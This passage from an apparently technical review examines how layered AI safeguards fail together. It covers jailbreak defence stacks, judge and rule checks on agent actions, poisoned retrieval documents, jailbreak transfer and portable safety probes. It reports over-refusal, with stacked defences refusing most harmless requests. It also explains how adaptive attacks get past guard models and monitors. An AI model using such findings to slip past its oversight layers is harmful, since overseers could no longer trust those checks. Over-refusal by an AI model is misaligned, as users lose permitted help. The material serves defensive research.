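Vicuna refused 8 of 100 harmless requests with no safeguards. The 60% rate predicted from the separate layers is the share of requests refused by at least one of the seven systems that each had a single safeguard. The full stack refused all 60 of these requests, plus 23 that Vicuna had not refused with any single safeguard, for a rate of 83%.

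Two layers probably contribute to this effect because they change how the target answers. The refusal-priming prompt makes a refusal more likely, and the perturbation aggregator then bases its decision on answers to altered copies of the request. A harmless request might get through with either layer alone but be rejected when both are used.

The 83% refusal rate was close to the 81% expected if the layers refused independently, but only by coincidence. The layers' separate refusals overlapped heavily, which lowered the total to 60%, and interactions between the layers added 23 percentage points. An evaluator who compared only the 81% and the 83% could wrongly conclude that the layers were independent.

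The full stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests in a separate set chosen to test excessive caution, while undefended Vicuna refused 16%. On Llama-2, the full stack refused every harmless request in both sets, though the undefended model already refused half of the first set and 88% of the second.

Some layers that did almost nothing against attacks still made the system refuse harmless requests. With the middle-layer probe alone, the system refused 26 of the 100 harmless requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed had set the probe's threshold to block only 1% of ordinary instructions, but the harmless requests in the test resembled the harmful ones. An evidence filter tuned on ordinary documents could similarly block many sound pages on medicine or security.

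Retrieval systems can also fail because of how developers connect their safeguards. *The Price of Safety* (2026) tested four defences for an agent that stores memories and searches them later. When the researchers wrapped the defences around one another, the component that re-sorts search results lost access to the memory store and failed on every question. The resulting crash made the fault easy to notice, and they fixed it before the reported tests. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

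### A different search changes the ranking

The guard model looked by far the best under the main search. Alotaibi and Ahmed then repeated the separate attacks on Vicuna with a different automated search method, which tried a median of 24 prompts per request instead of 720.

| Safeguard | Requests let through, main search | Requests let through, second search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
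| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly check | 74% | 24% |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The second search got 19% of requests past the guard, compared with 3% for the main search. It was less successful than the main search against every other safeguard, as expected from its fewer attempts. It succeeded least often against the refusal-priming prompt, which hadn't helped against the main search.

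Alotaibi and Ahmed note that the guard still held in 81% of attempts under the second search. However, 78% of attempts failed even against the undefended model. This comparison may understate the guard's benefit, because searches against a safeguard generally began with prompts from the undefended run and then had more time to improve them. Even so, the guard's advantage over no safeguard was far smaller than under the main search.

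The baseline was also lower for the second search. Two runs of it on undefended Vicuna correlated at 0.296 on average, less than half the figure for the main search. One of the 15 pairs without the guard exceeded this baseline by 0.030, but that is small compared with the differences of up to 0.223 among the three baseline estimates. No pair therefore clearly exceeded the baseline in either search, although the values of φ differed between them.

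The measured accuracy of other guard models also depends on the choice of prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested ten guard models. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was correct on 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of the new prompts that didn't come from public datasets.

This is a serious problem for predictions that combine results from different studies. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, multiplies published estimates of how often attacks get past each layer and adjusts for correlated failures. But if those estimates come from tests with different attacks, adjusting for correlation cannot make them apply to the same attacker.

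Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter is an extreme case. It blocked every prompt from one fixed attack and none from the main adaptive search. Multiplying its zero failure rate on the fixed attack by any other layer's failure rate would give a predicted failure rate of zero for the whole stack, regardless of φ.

### What remains unknown about the cause

Alotaibi and Ahmed expected the safeguards to fail together because they all protect the same target model. Several also depend on that model directly. For example, the probes read its internal activity, and the likelihood filter uses its estimates of how probable a text is. The results don't confirm this explanation, because request difficulty accounts for most of the correlation on Vicuna and the rest is hard to separate from noise.

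They don't rule it out either. A request may be difficult because of a weakness in the target, and the test requests or the shared grader may also contribute. To separate these causes, researchers would need to change the target while keeping the safeguards fixed. Replacing Vicuna with Llama-2 wasn't a clean test, because the researchers had to retrain the probes and the attack succeeded much less often.

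The method also works poorly for layers that almost never fail, because an evaluator has too few failures to measure how they overlap with another layer's. The guard model had this problem under the main search, even though its failures were the ones a developer would most want to know about.

The study can't show how a distilled evidence filter would behave, since it covers only single-turn prompts without retrieved documents. The probes are the closest to such a filter because they use the target's internal activity, but they weren't trained to reproduce its verdicts. Planting a document is also a different task from writing a jailbreak. The document has to appear in the search results and compete with other pages, and the user's question may be harmless.

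### Controls for a filter-and-generator study

Most of the controls would carry over to a test of a filter and a generator, with some changes.

| Control in the jailbreak study | Equivalent for a filter and a generator |
|---|---|
| Give the same prompts to every safeguard | Give both layers every document, including those the filter would block |
| Test the target with no safeguards | Test the generator with the filter off |
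| Repeat the attack on the undefended target | If an automated attack writes the documents, run it at least three times on the generator without a filter |
| Adjust for the difficulty of each request | Estimate each document's difficulty from the errors of other models |
| Check the grader against itself and a person | Grade identical answers consistently, and have people check a sample |
| Attack the assembled stack | Count wrong answers from the full system when it retrieves several documents |
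| Measure refusals of harmless requests | Measure how many correct answers the system loses when the filter removes useful documents |
| Use a second kind of search | Use misleading documents from at least two different sources or attacks |

Testing with the filter off is probably the most useful of these, because any estimate of p₂ depends on it. Maiorano (2026) used a similar control for language-model applications, simulating one system with no defences, two with a single kind of defence each, and one with a full set.

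Adjusting for difficulty needs the most care. Alotaibi and Ahmed could measure difficulty on the undefended target because they were comparing two safeguards around it. In a filter-and-generator test, the generator is one of the two layers being compared, so adjusting for its failures would remove the association the evaluator wants to measure. The evaluator therefore has to estimate difficulty using models outside the pair.

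If the misleading documents are fixed in advance, the evaluator can instead repeat the attack to see how often the generator's answers to the same documents change. Turning off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated 700 prompts with sampling off, 6.3% of the answers differed, because small numerical differences changed which word the model chose. If a generator's errors vary from run to run, even a filter that copied its typical behaviour perfectly would have a φ below 1.

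## Shared errors among rules, judges and models from different developers

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards against a program that kept searching for prompts they would miss. But many misleading documents, such as outdated guidelines, careless summaries and honest mistakes, don't come from an attacker. A filter of a different kind from the generator, or from a different company, might make different mistakes on these documents. Yang tested both ideas on agent actions, without an adaptive attacker, and found much more support for changing the kind of check than for changing the company.

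### Rules and judges on the same 560 actions

An AI agent with access to tools can delete a database or publish a password in a single step, so developers often check each action before it runs. Yang used 1,119 proposed actions, each labelled allow, warn or block. The main analysis covers the 560 that a check should block.

One layer was a set of 174 rules that each checked the text of the action for a pattern, without using a language model. The other four layers were LLM judges, which are general language models prompted to give a verdict. One judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the other three were Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

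Any layer could also refer an action to a person for review. The stricter of Yang's two counts treats a referral as a miss, because the layer has not stopped the action. The results below use the stricter count unless stated otherwise. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate was 9.8% under the stricter count but 1.4% if referrals counted as catches. Switching between the two counts reversed five of Yang's conclusions. An evidence filter that marks some pages "uncertain" raises the same counting problem unless somebody reads those pages.

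### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' miss rates)

For two layers, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their miss rates. The result is how many independent layers, each with that average miss rate, would together let through the same share of cases.

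In the running example at a φ of 0.43, each layer fails on 10% of misleading documents and both fail on 4.9%, so the pair is equivalent to ln(0.049) / ln(0.1), or about 1.3, independent layers. The same formula gives 2 for a pair that fails independently and 1 for a pair that always fails on the same documents.

The minimum is above 1 when the layers have different miss rates. With miss rates of 10% and 50%, complete overlap gives 1.54, which could be mistaken for partial independence. Yang therefore reports the minimum for each combination.

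| Layers | Actions that all of them missed, out of 560 | Equivalent layers | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 1.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 1.44 | 1.17 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 | 1.13 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| Rules and Opus | 7 | 2.09 | 1.06 |

The two-layer rows show the lowest and highest results for each type of pair. Any two judges counted as 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus one judge counted as 1.86 to 2.09. The median φ was 0.43 between judges and 0.01 between the rules and a judge.

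The rules and any single judge together missed 7 to 14 actions, fewer than the 19 that got past all four judges. But if referrals count as catches, only five actions got past all four judges, fewer than got past three of the four pairings of the rules with a judge.

Pairing judges from different companies helped little. GPT-5.5 and a Claude model were together equivalent to 1.34 to 1.44 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for two Claude models. This gain is uncertain because the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that didn't record the exact model version. Yang then tested a DeepSeek model on 431 of the actions, keeping complete records. Pairing it with each of the other judges was equivalent to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, no better than two Claude models, while pairing it with the rules was equivalent to 1.83 layers.

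*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a review of AI systems that build and test software, gives some likely reasons why models from different developers share errors. Developers train on overlapping public text, distil or fine-tune from common base models, and evaluate their models on the same tests. Two models sold by different companies can therefore share errors passed on by distillation.

The pattern was more stable than the individual miss rates. If referrals count as catches, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 actions, while the older Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in a repeat collection. Sonnet 4.6 also raised false alarms on 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. But when Yang repeated the analysis with fixed versions of the Claude models, pairs of judges were again worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules plus a judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18.

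### An independent layer can still be weak

Yang's count measures how independent the layers are, not how much protection they provide. Two independent layers that each miss half of all cases count as two layers, even though a quarter of the cases get past both.

The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in two of Yang's three collections. In the third, which covers cloud accounts, databases and similar systems, they missed 46 of 87, or 52.9%. The default rules were not written for that domain. The 6% figures are optimistic, because the developers had tuned the rules on one of those two collections and added more after seeing which actions the rules missed in the other.

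A weak layer can still help if its misses are independent of the other layers' misses. Suppose a developer adds rules to the running example, where 49 misleading documents get past both the filter and the generator. If the rules miss 52.9% of documents, whether or not the other layers miss them too, about 26 joint failures remain. If they miss 6%, about three remain. The benefit of independence therefore depends heavily on how well the rules cover the subject.

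Improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the stack. Yang tested an extra pack of rules for cloud systems, which lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. To see what this added, Yang counted the actions that each of the four possible groups of three judges missed but an extra layer caught.

| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, summed over the four groups |
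|---|---|---|
| Default rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Default rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% on average | 22 |
| Simple list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The cloud pack added nothing, because all four judges had already caught every action it newly caught in the unfamiliar collection. The simple pattern list missed most actions but caught a few that three judges had missed.

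The pack also made the rules look less independent. In that collection, φ between the rules and Sonnet rose from 0.18 to 0.27 when referrals counted as catches. The rules and Sonnet still both missed three actions, but the rules now missed fewer of the actions that Sonnet caught. A developer could see the same result after training an evidence filter on false pages that the generator already resists. The filter's accuracy and its φ with the generator would both rise, but users would receive as many wrong answers as before.

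### Why the rules may not be independent

A φ close to zero doesn't prove independence, because a small test can miss a real association. Before collecting the new Claude verdicts, Yang set a stricter standard based on the odds ratio. The ratio compares the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss with the odds that it misses one the rules catch. A ratio of 1 means no association, and Yang required the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between 0.5 and 2.

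With referrals counted as catches, no pair met this standard. Three of the four pairs had too few joint misses to meet it even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. For the rules and Sonnet, the interval was 0.36 to 1.35, so the two layers might tend to miss different actions. Under the strict counting, that pair's interval of 0.51 to 1.59 was within the limits, but the result was no longer significant once Yang corrected for testing four pairs. The other three pairs again did not meet the standard.

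Yang also tried a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3. With referrals counted as catches, all four pairs passed, but so did the pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose failures clearly overlap. Yang therefore rejected the test.

All three of Yang's collections came from the project that wrote the rules. Yang also tested the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky code snippets from another team, and the results were less encouraging. The rules missed 431 snippets, and the judges missed between 336 and 407 each. On a scale where 0 means failures overlap completely and 1 means they are independent, the rules plus a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored only 0.11 to 0.19. Adding the rules to a judge therefore still helped more than adding a second judge, but the rules' failures overlapped substantially with the judges'.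 These results may be more realistic for a filter that will process unfamiliar documents.

Yang also tried to estimate how much of the overlap between judges came from shared difficulty, measuring each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. When the measure included only the other two judges, difficulty explained 61.8% of the joint misses beyond what the product rule predicts. Adding the rules to the measure reduced this to 48.1%. With referrals counted as catches, the two figures were 53.9% and 31.8%.

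The rules' misses are weak evidence of which actions are hard for judges, so including them makes the measure less accurate. But two judges also give only a rough measure. The data don't determine the correct share, so the unexplained part isn't evidence of a particular flaw the judges have in common. Yang tested one possible flaw, susceptibility to disguised or encoded commands, and found that these commands fooled two judges at once less often than other actions did.

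### The same wrong answers from different companies

Larger studies of language models support Yang's finding about companies. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one behind the medical filter, analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. They checked whether two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

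| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice | Increase when both models come from one company, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% | 2.2 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% | 6.6 |

The last column adjusts for differences in accuracy and, on Hugging Face, for features such as model size and architecture. Sharing an architecture added another 7.6 points on Hugging Face. These effects are small compared with the general agreement between models.

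Random choice is a low baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. The rates also don't show how often two models fail on the same question, so they can't be converted into φ. They matter for filters because a judge is likely to approve a wrong answer that it would have given itself. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself, mostly because it accepted such answers.

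In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from six families, controlling for how hard each question was and how attractive each wrong answer was. For each pair of models, they estimated both from the remaining models' answers. Some pairs still failed together, and chose the same wrong answers, more often than these estimates predicted. Judges also tended to approve more wrong answers from models whose errors resembled their own, with a correlation of about 0.51. When a group of judges voted on an answer, giving less weight to judges with overlapping errors raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points over a simple majority vote.

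Using two different models is better than using the same one twice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models. But errors were not clearly more correlated within a model family than across families. The lower correlation between different models fits Nogueira and colleagues' finding that voting among AI-written versions of a program helped least when all the versions came from one model.

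### Large panels with few independent votes

If one model from a different company helps only a little, a developer might try adding several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. An evidence filter makes a similar decision when it checks whether a passage supports an answer. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

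Kohli estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth from its average φ of 0.391:

effective votes = number of judges / (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average φ)

Nine judges are therefore worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. A panel with the same average φ can never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes, however many judges it has. This figure measures the value of votes, so it isn't interchangeable with Yang's count of layers.

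The nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item.

Shared difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Yang's estimates are much higher, but the two studies define difficulty differently. Kohli used disagreement among people, whereas Yang used mistakes by other layers, mostly language models. An item that is easy for people but that every model gets wrong counts as easy in Kohli's study and hard in Yang's. Developers need to find such items when they combine a filter with a generator, so measuring difficulty only with other models could hide a serious weakness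 that the two share.

A panel's majority vote can also reject a correct answer that one of its models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

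Not every task produces this much overlap. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), models searched computer logs for signs of an attack. Only one of their 37 different false alarms on raw logs came from two models, and none came from three or more. But models have more ways to differ in this task, because they can raise a false alarm about any of many log entries, while a filter judging a single page can be wrong in only one way. The study also didn't measure overlap in missed attacks, which are more like false pages that get through a filter.

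### Whether abler models err more alike

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are after allowing for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Their measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

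In the running example at φ = 0.43, the two layers are both right on 849 documents and both wrong on 49, so they agree on 89.8%. Independent layers would agree on 82%, so the similarity is (0.898 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.43. This matches φ because both layers have the same failure rate. For questions with several options, the measure also uses the probability each model gives each answer.

They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy. Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared more errors. On the Helm leaderboard, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy raised agreement on wrong answers by about 5.5 percentage points, more than twice the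 effect of both models coming from the same company.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. All nine gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. In a separate experiment, stronger models trained on weaker models' labels improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. This is some reason to try training a filter on another model's labels, although the experiment covered general language tasks and didn't measure joint failures.

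The 2026 evidence is more mixed. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 models on common-sense problems and found the most overlap in failures among weaker open models and the least between Claude Opus 4.7 and the others. But the study divided the number of problems that both models failed by the number that at least one failed, which makes weak models look more alike. Two independent models that each fail half the time would score 0.33 on this measure, while two that each fail 10% of the time would score 0.05.

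*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) found the opposite pattern on 190 false scientific claims. A panel of three small judge models unanimously accepted 10 of the claims, and a panel of three larger ones unanimously accepted 21. Majorities on the two panels accepted nearly the same number, about 40 and 44, so the larger models mainly agreed more often when they were wrong. This is only one comparison on one set of claims.

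On balance, the evidence suggests that more capable models make more similar errors, at least on questions with fixed answers. It is unclear whether this still holds for the leading models of late 2026. Better models can still make a system safer, even if their errors are more correlated. If both layers' failure rates fell from 10% to 5% while φ rose from 0.43 to 0.6, joint failures would fall from 4.9% to about 3.1%.

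### A different design with the same information

Changing a filter's design may not stop it from sharing the generator's errors if both still learn from and read the same material. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared LLM judges with "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. They expected the two to make different mistakes.

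Three LLM judges each gave verdicts on 84 items where Jev, a commercial decision model, had made some of its most confident errors. Of the 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's error, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive LLM judges also repeated most of these errors.

Some of the "errors" may be reasonable judgements, because most of Jev's confident errors on items with several human ratings were on items where the raters disagreed. The result is still a reason for caution about distilled filters, which often return scores instead of text. The Decider's developers used an OpenAI model to label some of its training data, and one of the LLM judges came from the same model family. Rao and Callison-Burch name shared training data as one possible cause but couldn't separate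 its effect from that of other causes.

Giving judges different information had a much larger effect in Zhou and Lin's study. When they gave the same three small models a trusted reference with each claim, the number of the 190 scientific claims that all three wrongly accepted fell from 10 to zero. The judges missed far fewer claims overall, but their remaining misses were still correlated, with an average φ of 0.11 when they read full abstracts.

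Another test gave the judges passages from a simple keyword search, which often failed to find the right evidence. When the judges used one retrieved passage per claim to recheck every claim that a majority had accepted, the share of false claims accepted fell from 21.1% to 1.6%. The share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%. An evidence filter that checks pages against a separate reference collection could reject many sound pages in the same way. It would also need a reference collection that doesn't contain the same false claims as the pages it checks.

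### Checking where a document came from

Of the alternatives, a provenance filter, which checks a document's source instead of its claims, has been tested most directly on retrieved documents. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (Yingyan He, 2026) tests one in a system that answers questions about UK building rules, such as how wide an escape stair must be. The filter keeps a list of approved documents with a digital fingerprint of each one. It ranks passages from any other document so low that they never reach the generator.

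He tested the filter on 72 questions with planted false information, asking each question three times.

| Defence | Attacker's answer given | Correct answer given | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 42.1% | 0% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 85.7% | 0% |
| Provenance filter and check of the answer's citations | 0% | 19.4% | 76.9% |

The provenance filter alone gave by far the most correct answers. Adding a model that checked whether the cited text supported each answer reduced successful attacks to zero, but mainly because the system refused to answer most questions. The combination served users worse than the filter alone, even though the two layers were very different.

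None of the planted documents was on the approved list, so the filter was certain to recognise them as unapproved. The test therefore shows what happens when the list is right, but not how often approved documents contain errors. The filter would pass every such document. A provenance filter and a generator could both fail on an out-of-date official guideline, though the filter would fail because the guideline is on the list, not because the text is persuasive.

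The few remaining successes came through a graph of facts that the system also builds from its documents. The graph contains short descriptions with no record of their source. False claims reached the generator through these descriptions, which the filter never checked.

If a developer closed this gap, the system would probably start to answer fewer questions correctly whenever somebody forgot to approve a new document. When He added a genuine amendment without approving it, the filter blocked its passages, but the system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly. With the amendment approved, it answered 16 correctly. The amendment's wording had reached the generator through the graph, just as the false claims had.

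Other systems rank sources instead of approving or rejecting them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) multiplies a health document's similarity to the question by a weight for its source, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed work and 0.50 for a blog. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 would score 0.45 and rank below a journal article with a similarity of 0.6, which would score 0.57. The weights are assumptions, not learned from data, so they don't depend on which documents the generator tends to rely on. But a flawed journal article gets the same weight as a sound one.

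Some methods for estimating reliability can reintroduce shared errors. *ReliableRAG* (2026) can use fixed scores for each source or have a language model score each document, but that model may have learned the same falsehoods as the generator. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) gives more weight to sources that agree with the weighted majority, which could favor sources that repeat a common myth.

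The evidence for other kinds of check is less direct. Yang tested text rules on agent actions, where dangerous commands often contain recognisable patterns, but a false claim about zinc can appear in ordinary medical language with no pattern to match. Kim, Sohn and colleagues trained a medical filter on human labels and applied it to retrieved passages, but didn't measure whether it failed on the same passages as the generator.

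Some evidence suggests that human labels would help. Human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the scale where Kohli's nine models were worth 2.2. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research. Combining labels from several people should therefore cancel out more individual mistakes than combining labels from several models, but it would not remove a myth that most of the labellers believe.

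## What jailbreak transfer shows about shared weaknesses

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes on ordinary questions, and they can also be vulnerable to the same attacks. A jailbreak transfers when an attacker develops it on one model and it works on another.

Research supports parts of the argument that if a jailbreak works on a generator, it should also get past a filter distilled from that generator. The argument assumes that jailbreaks transfer between models because the models share a weakness, and that distillation makes models more alike. The weakest part is the step from these assumptions to the filter's failure, because making a model comply with a request is different from making it classify the request as safe.

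### Early claims and later tests

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that short texts found by automated search on open models also made other models, including GPT-3.5, answer harmful requests. Many researchers concluded that such texts would work on almost any model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested that conclusion on 13 open models. They measured how much each text raised the share of harmful requests that a model answered. They reproduced some of the 2023 results, including transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. The average increase was zero for three open models trained for safety on preferences between answers (Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-β).

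Transfer also failed in both directions between the 7-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat. But even texts developed directly on the larger version raised its share of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average. A text that barely works on the model it was developed on has little effect to transfer, so these failures don't show that the two versions have different weaknesses.

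### Similar models share more jailbreaks

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) tested 33 kinds of jailbreak on 20 open models to find what determines transfer. For each of the 380 ordered pairs of models, they also measured how similarly the two models represent harmless prompts internally. Jailbreaks transferred more often when the models' representations were more similar and when the jailbreak worked strongly on the first model. The main evidence for this trend is a set of plots, without a single correlation coefficient.

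Jailbreaks that ask the model to adopt a persona transferred far more often than those that use ciphers. Angell and colleagues think that natural-language attacks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. Ciphers may also transfer less often because some models can't decode them and so can't follow the request inside.

Two other studies support a link between transfer and models' internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports that attacks constructed in a language model's internal representations succeeded on that model but failed on others. In models that also read images, such attacks transferred when the models' representations were sufficiently aligned. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* identifies three measures that correlate strongly with transfer, all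 related to the internal pattern that drives refusals. The meaning of the prompt correlated only weakly with transfer.

Angell and colleagues then used distillation to test whether similarity causes transfer. They trained student models on a teacher's answers to harmless requests. To preserve the students' safeguards, they added 5,120 examples of the students' own refusals. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in the student-teacher pair that changed most, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Few pairs in the original comparison had exceeded 0.5. In all three student-teacher pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher.

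This result is the most relevant to a distilled filter because it concerns how the teacher responds to inputs that have already succeeded against the student. Distilling one Llama 3 model into a smaller one hardly changed how similar they were, probably because they were already much alike. A filter from the same model family as the generator may therefore share many of its weaknesses even before distillation.

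### Why more transfer need not mean more joint failures

A transfer rate is the share of inputs beating one model that also beat another. If p₁ is the first model's failure rate on a fixed set of inputs and p₂ is the second's, the formula for the joint rate gives:

transfer rate = p₂ + φ·√(p₂(1−p₂)(1−p₁) / p₁)

The same transfer rate can come from independent failures or from strongly correlated ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts jailbreak the first model and 50 of those also jailbreak the second, a transfer rate of 50%. If 500 of the 1,000 prompts jailbreak the second model, the correlation between the models' failures (φ) is zero, because prompts that jailbreak the first model are no more likely than others to jailbreak the second. If only 100 of the 1,000 jailbreak the second model, φ is 0.44.

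Angell and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing the same teacher before and after distillation. But distillation can also change which jailbreaks work on the student. Suppose 100 jailbreaks work on the student before training, and 40 of them also work on the teacher. If training makes the student stricter, perhaps only the 50 strongest still work on it, and 30 of those work on the teacher. The transfer rate has risen from 40% to 60%, but the number of jailbreaks that work on both models has fallen from 40 to 30.

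The rise in transfer was consistent across three model pairs and several thresholds for a strong jailbreak, so distillation probably made the models' weaknesses more alike. The transfer rates alone don't show how many more inputs would jailbreak both models. Distilling the same student from a third model and testing it against the original teacher would help separate copied weaknesses from a general change in strictness.

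### What students and fine-tuned models inherit

A student model can copy its teacher's ordinary behaviour without copying its resistance to attack. Meade and colleagues trained a Llama 2 base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. On five sets of harmful requests with no attack, the student gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time and the teacher never did. But the student was much easier to jailbreak than the teacher. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' student models failed on many prompts that their teacher refused.

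Such failures are a reason to test a distilled filter by attacking it directly, even if it agrees with its teacher on ordinary documents. These failures harm users only when the generator fails too.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, preserves more of the original's weaknesses. *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) developed jailbreaks on several openly released models and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of each. The jailbreaks worked much better on versions of the model they were developed on than on versions of unrelated models. A simple classifier could predict which jailbreaks would transfer from the original model's internal activity, so part of the weakness was present before fine-tuning.

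Tan and colleagues measured the share of all prompts that beat both models, which corresponds to the joint failure rate. Their fine-tuned models still wrote answers rather than classifying text, but the team cites earlier work that found similar transfer to fine-tuned text classifiers. This is another reason to start an evidence filter from a different model family from the generator's. Models may also come to share weaknesses through subliminal learning. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) set out to measure this effect for unsafe behaviour.

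### Safety monitors that work on other models

Research on safety monitors provides separate evidence that models represent things in similar ways. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) trained probes like the two in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack to detect unsafe answers from a model's internal activity, then applied each probe to other models without retraining it.

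Two models' internal activity isn't directly comparable, much as grid references from two differently drawn maps aren't. Bakker and Louizos therefore chose 600 prompts as landmarks and described each answer by how far its internal activity was from that of each landmark. They measured distance as an angle:

angle = arccos(u·v / (|u||v|))

Here u is the list of numbers describing the model's internal activity for the answer, and v is the corresponding list for the landmark. Every answer becomes a list of 600 angles, regardless of model size. Probes that used the angles transferred well between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while probes that used the raw activity did no better than chance.

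The table shows the percent chance that each probe rates a random unsafe answer as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 50.

| Model on which the probe runs | BeaverTails prompts | Toxic-chat prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on | 94.9 | 87.5 |
| Another of the six main models | 86.4 | 83.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 79.2 | 87.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 63.0 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 57.5 | 66.9 |

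The six main models came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, so independently trained models evidently share much of their structure. The weaker results for Gemma and GPT-OSS show that this similarity has limits. But the BeaverTails figures for the last three models are imprecise because only 1.0% to 4.8% of their answers were unsafe.

Two models can represent harm in similar ways without making the same mistakes about what is harmful. The similarity might help an attack transfer between models, but it also helps a good monitor transfer. The experiment can't measure shared mistakes, because Llama Guard 3 supplied the labels for both training and testing. If a probe reproduced one of Llama Guard's errors, the test would count that error as a correct answer.

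### Complying and judging are different tasks

A jailbreak may stop a model from refusing even though the model still recognises the harm. *HARC* (2026) finds that the internal patterns that correspond to recognising harm and to refusing are largely separate in the later layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so one can be active without the other. It hypothesises that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal pattern whether or not the harm pattern is present. If so, the same model might answer a harmful request and still label it harmful when asked to classify it.

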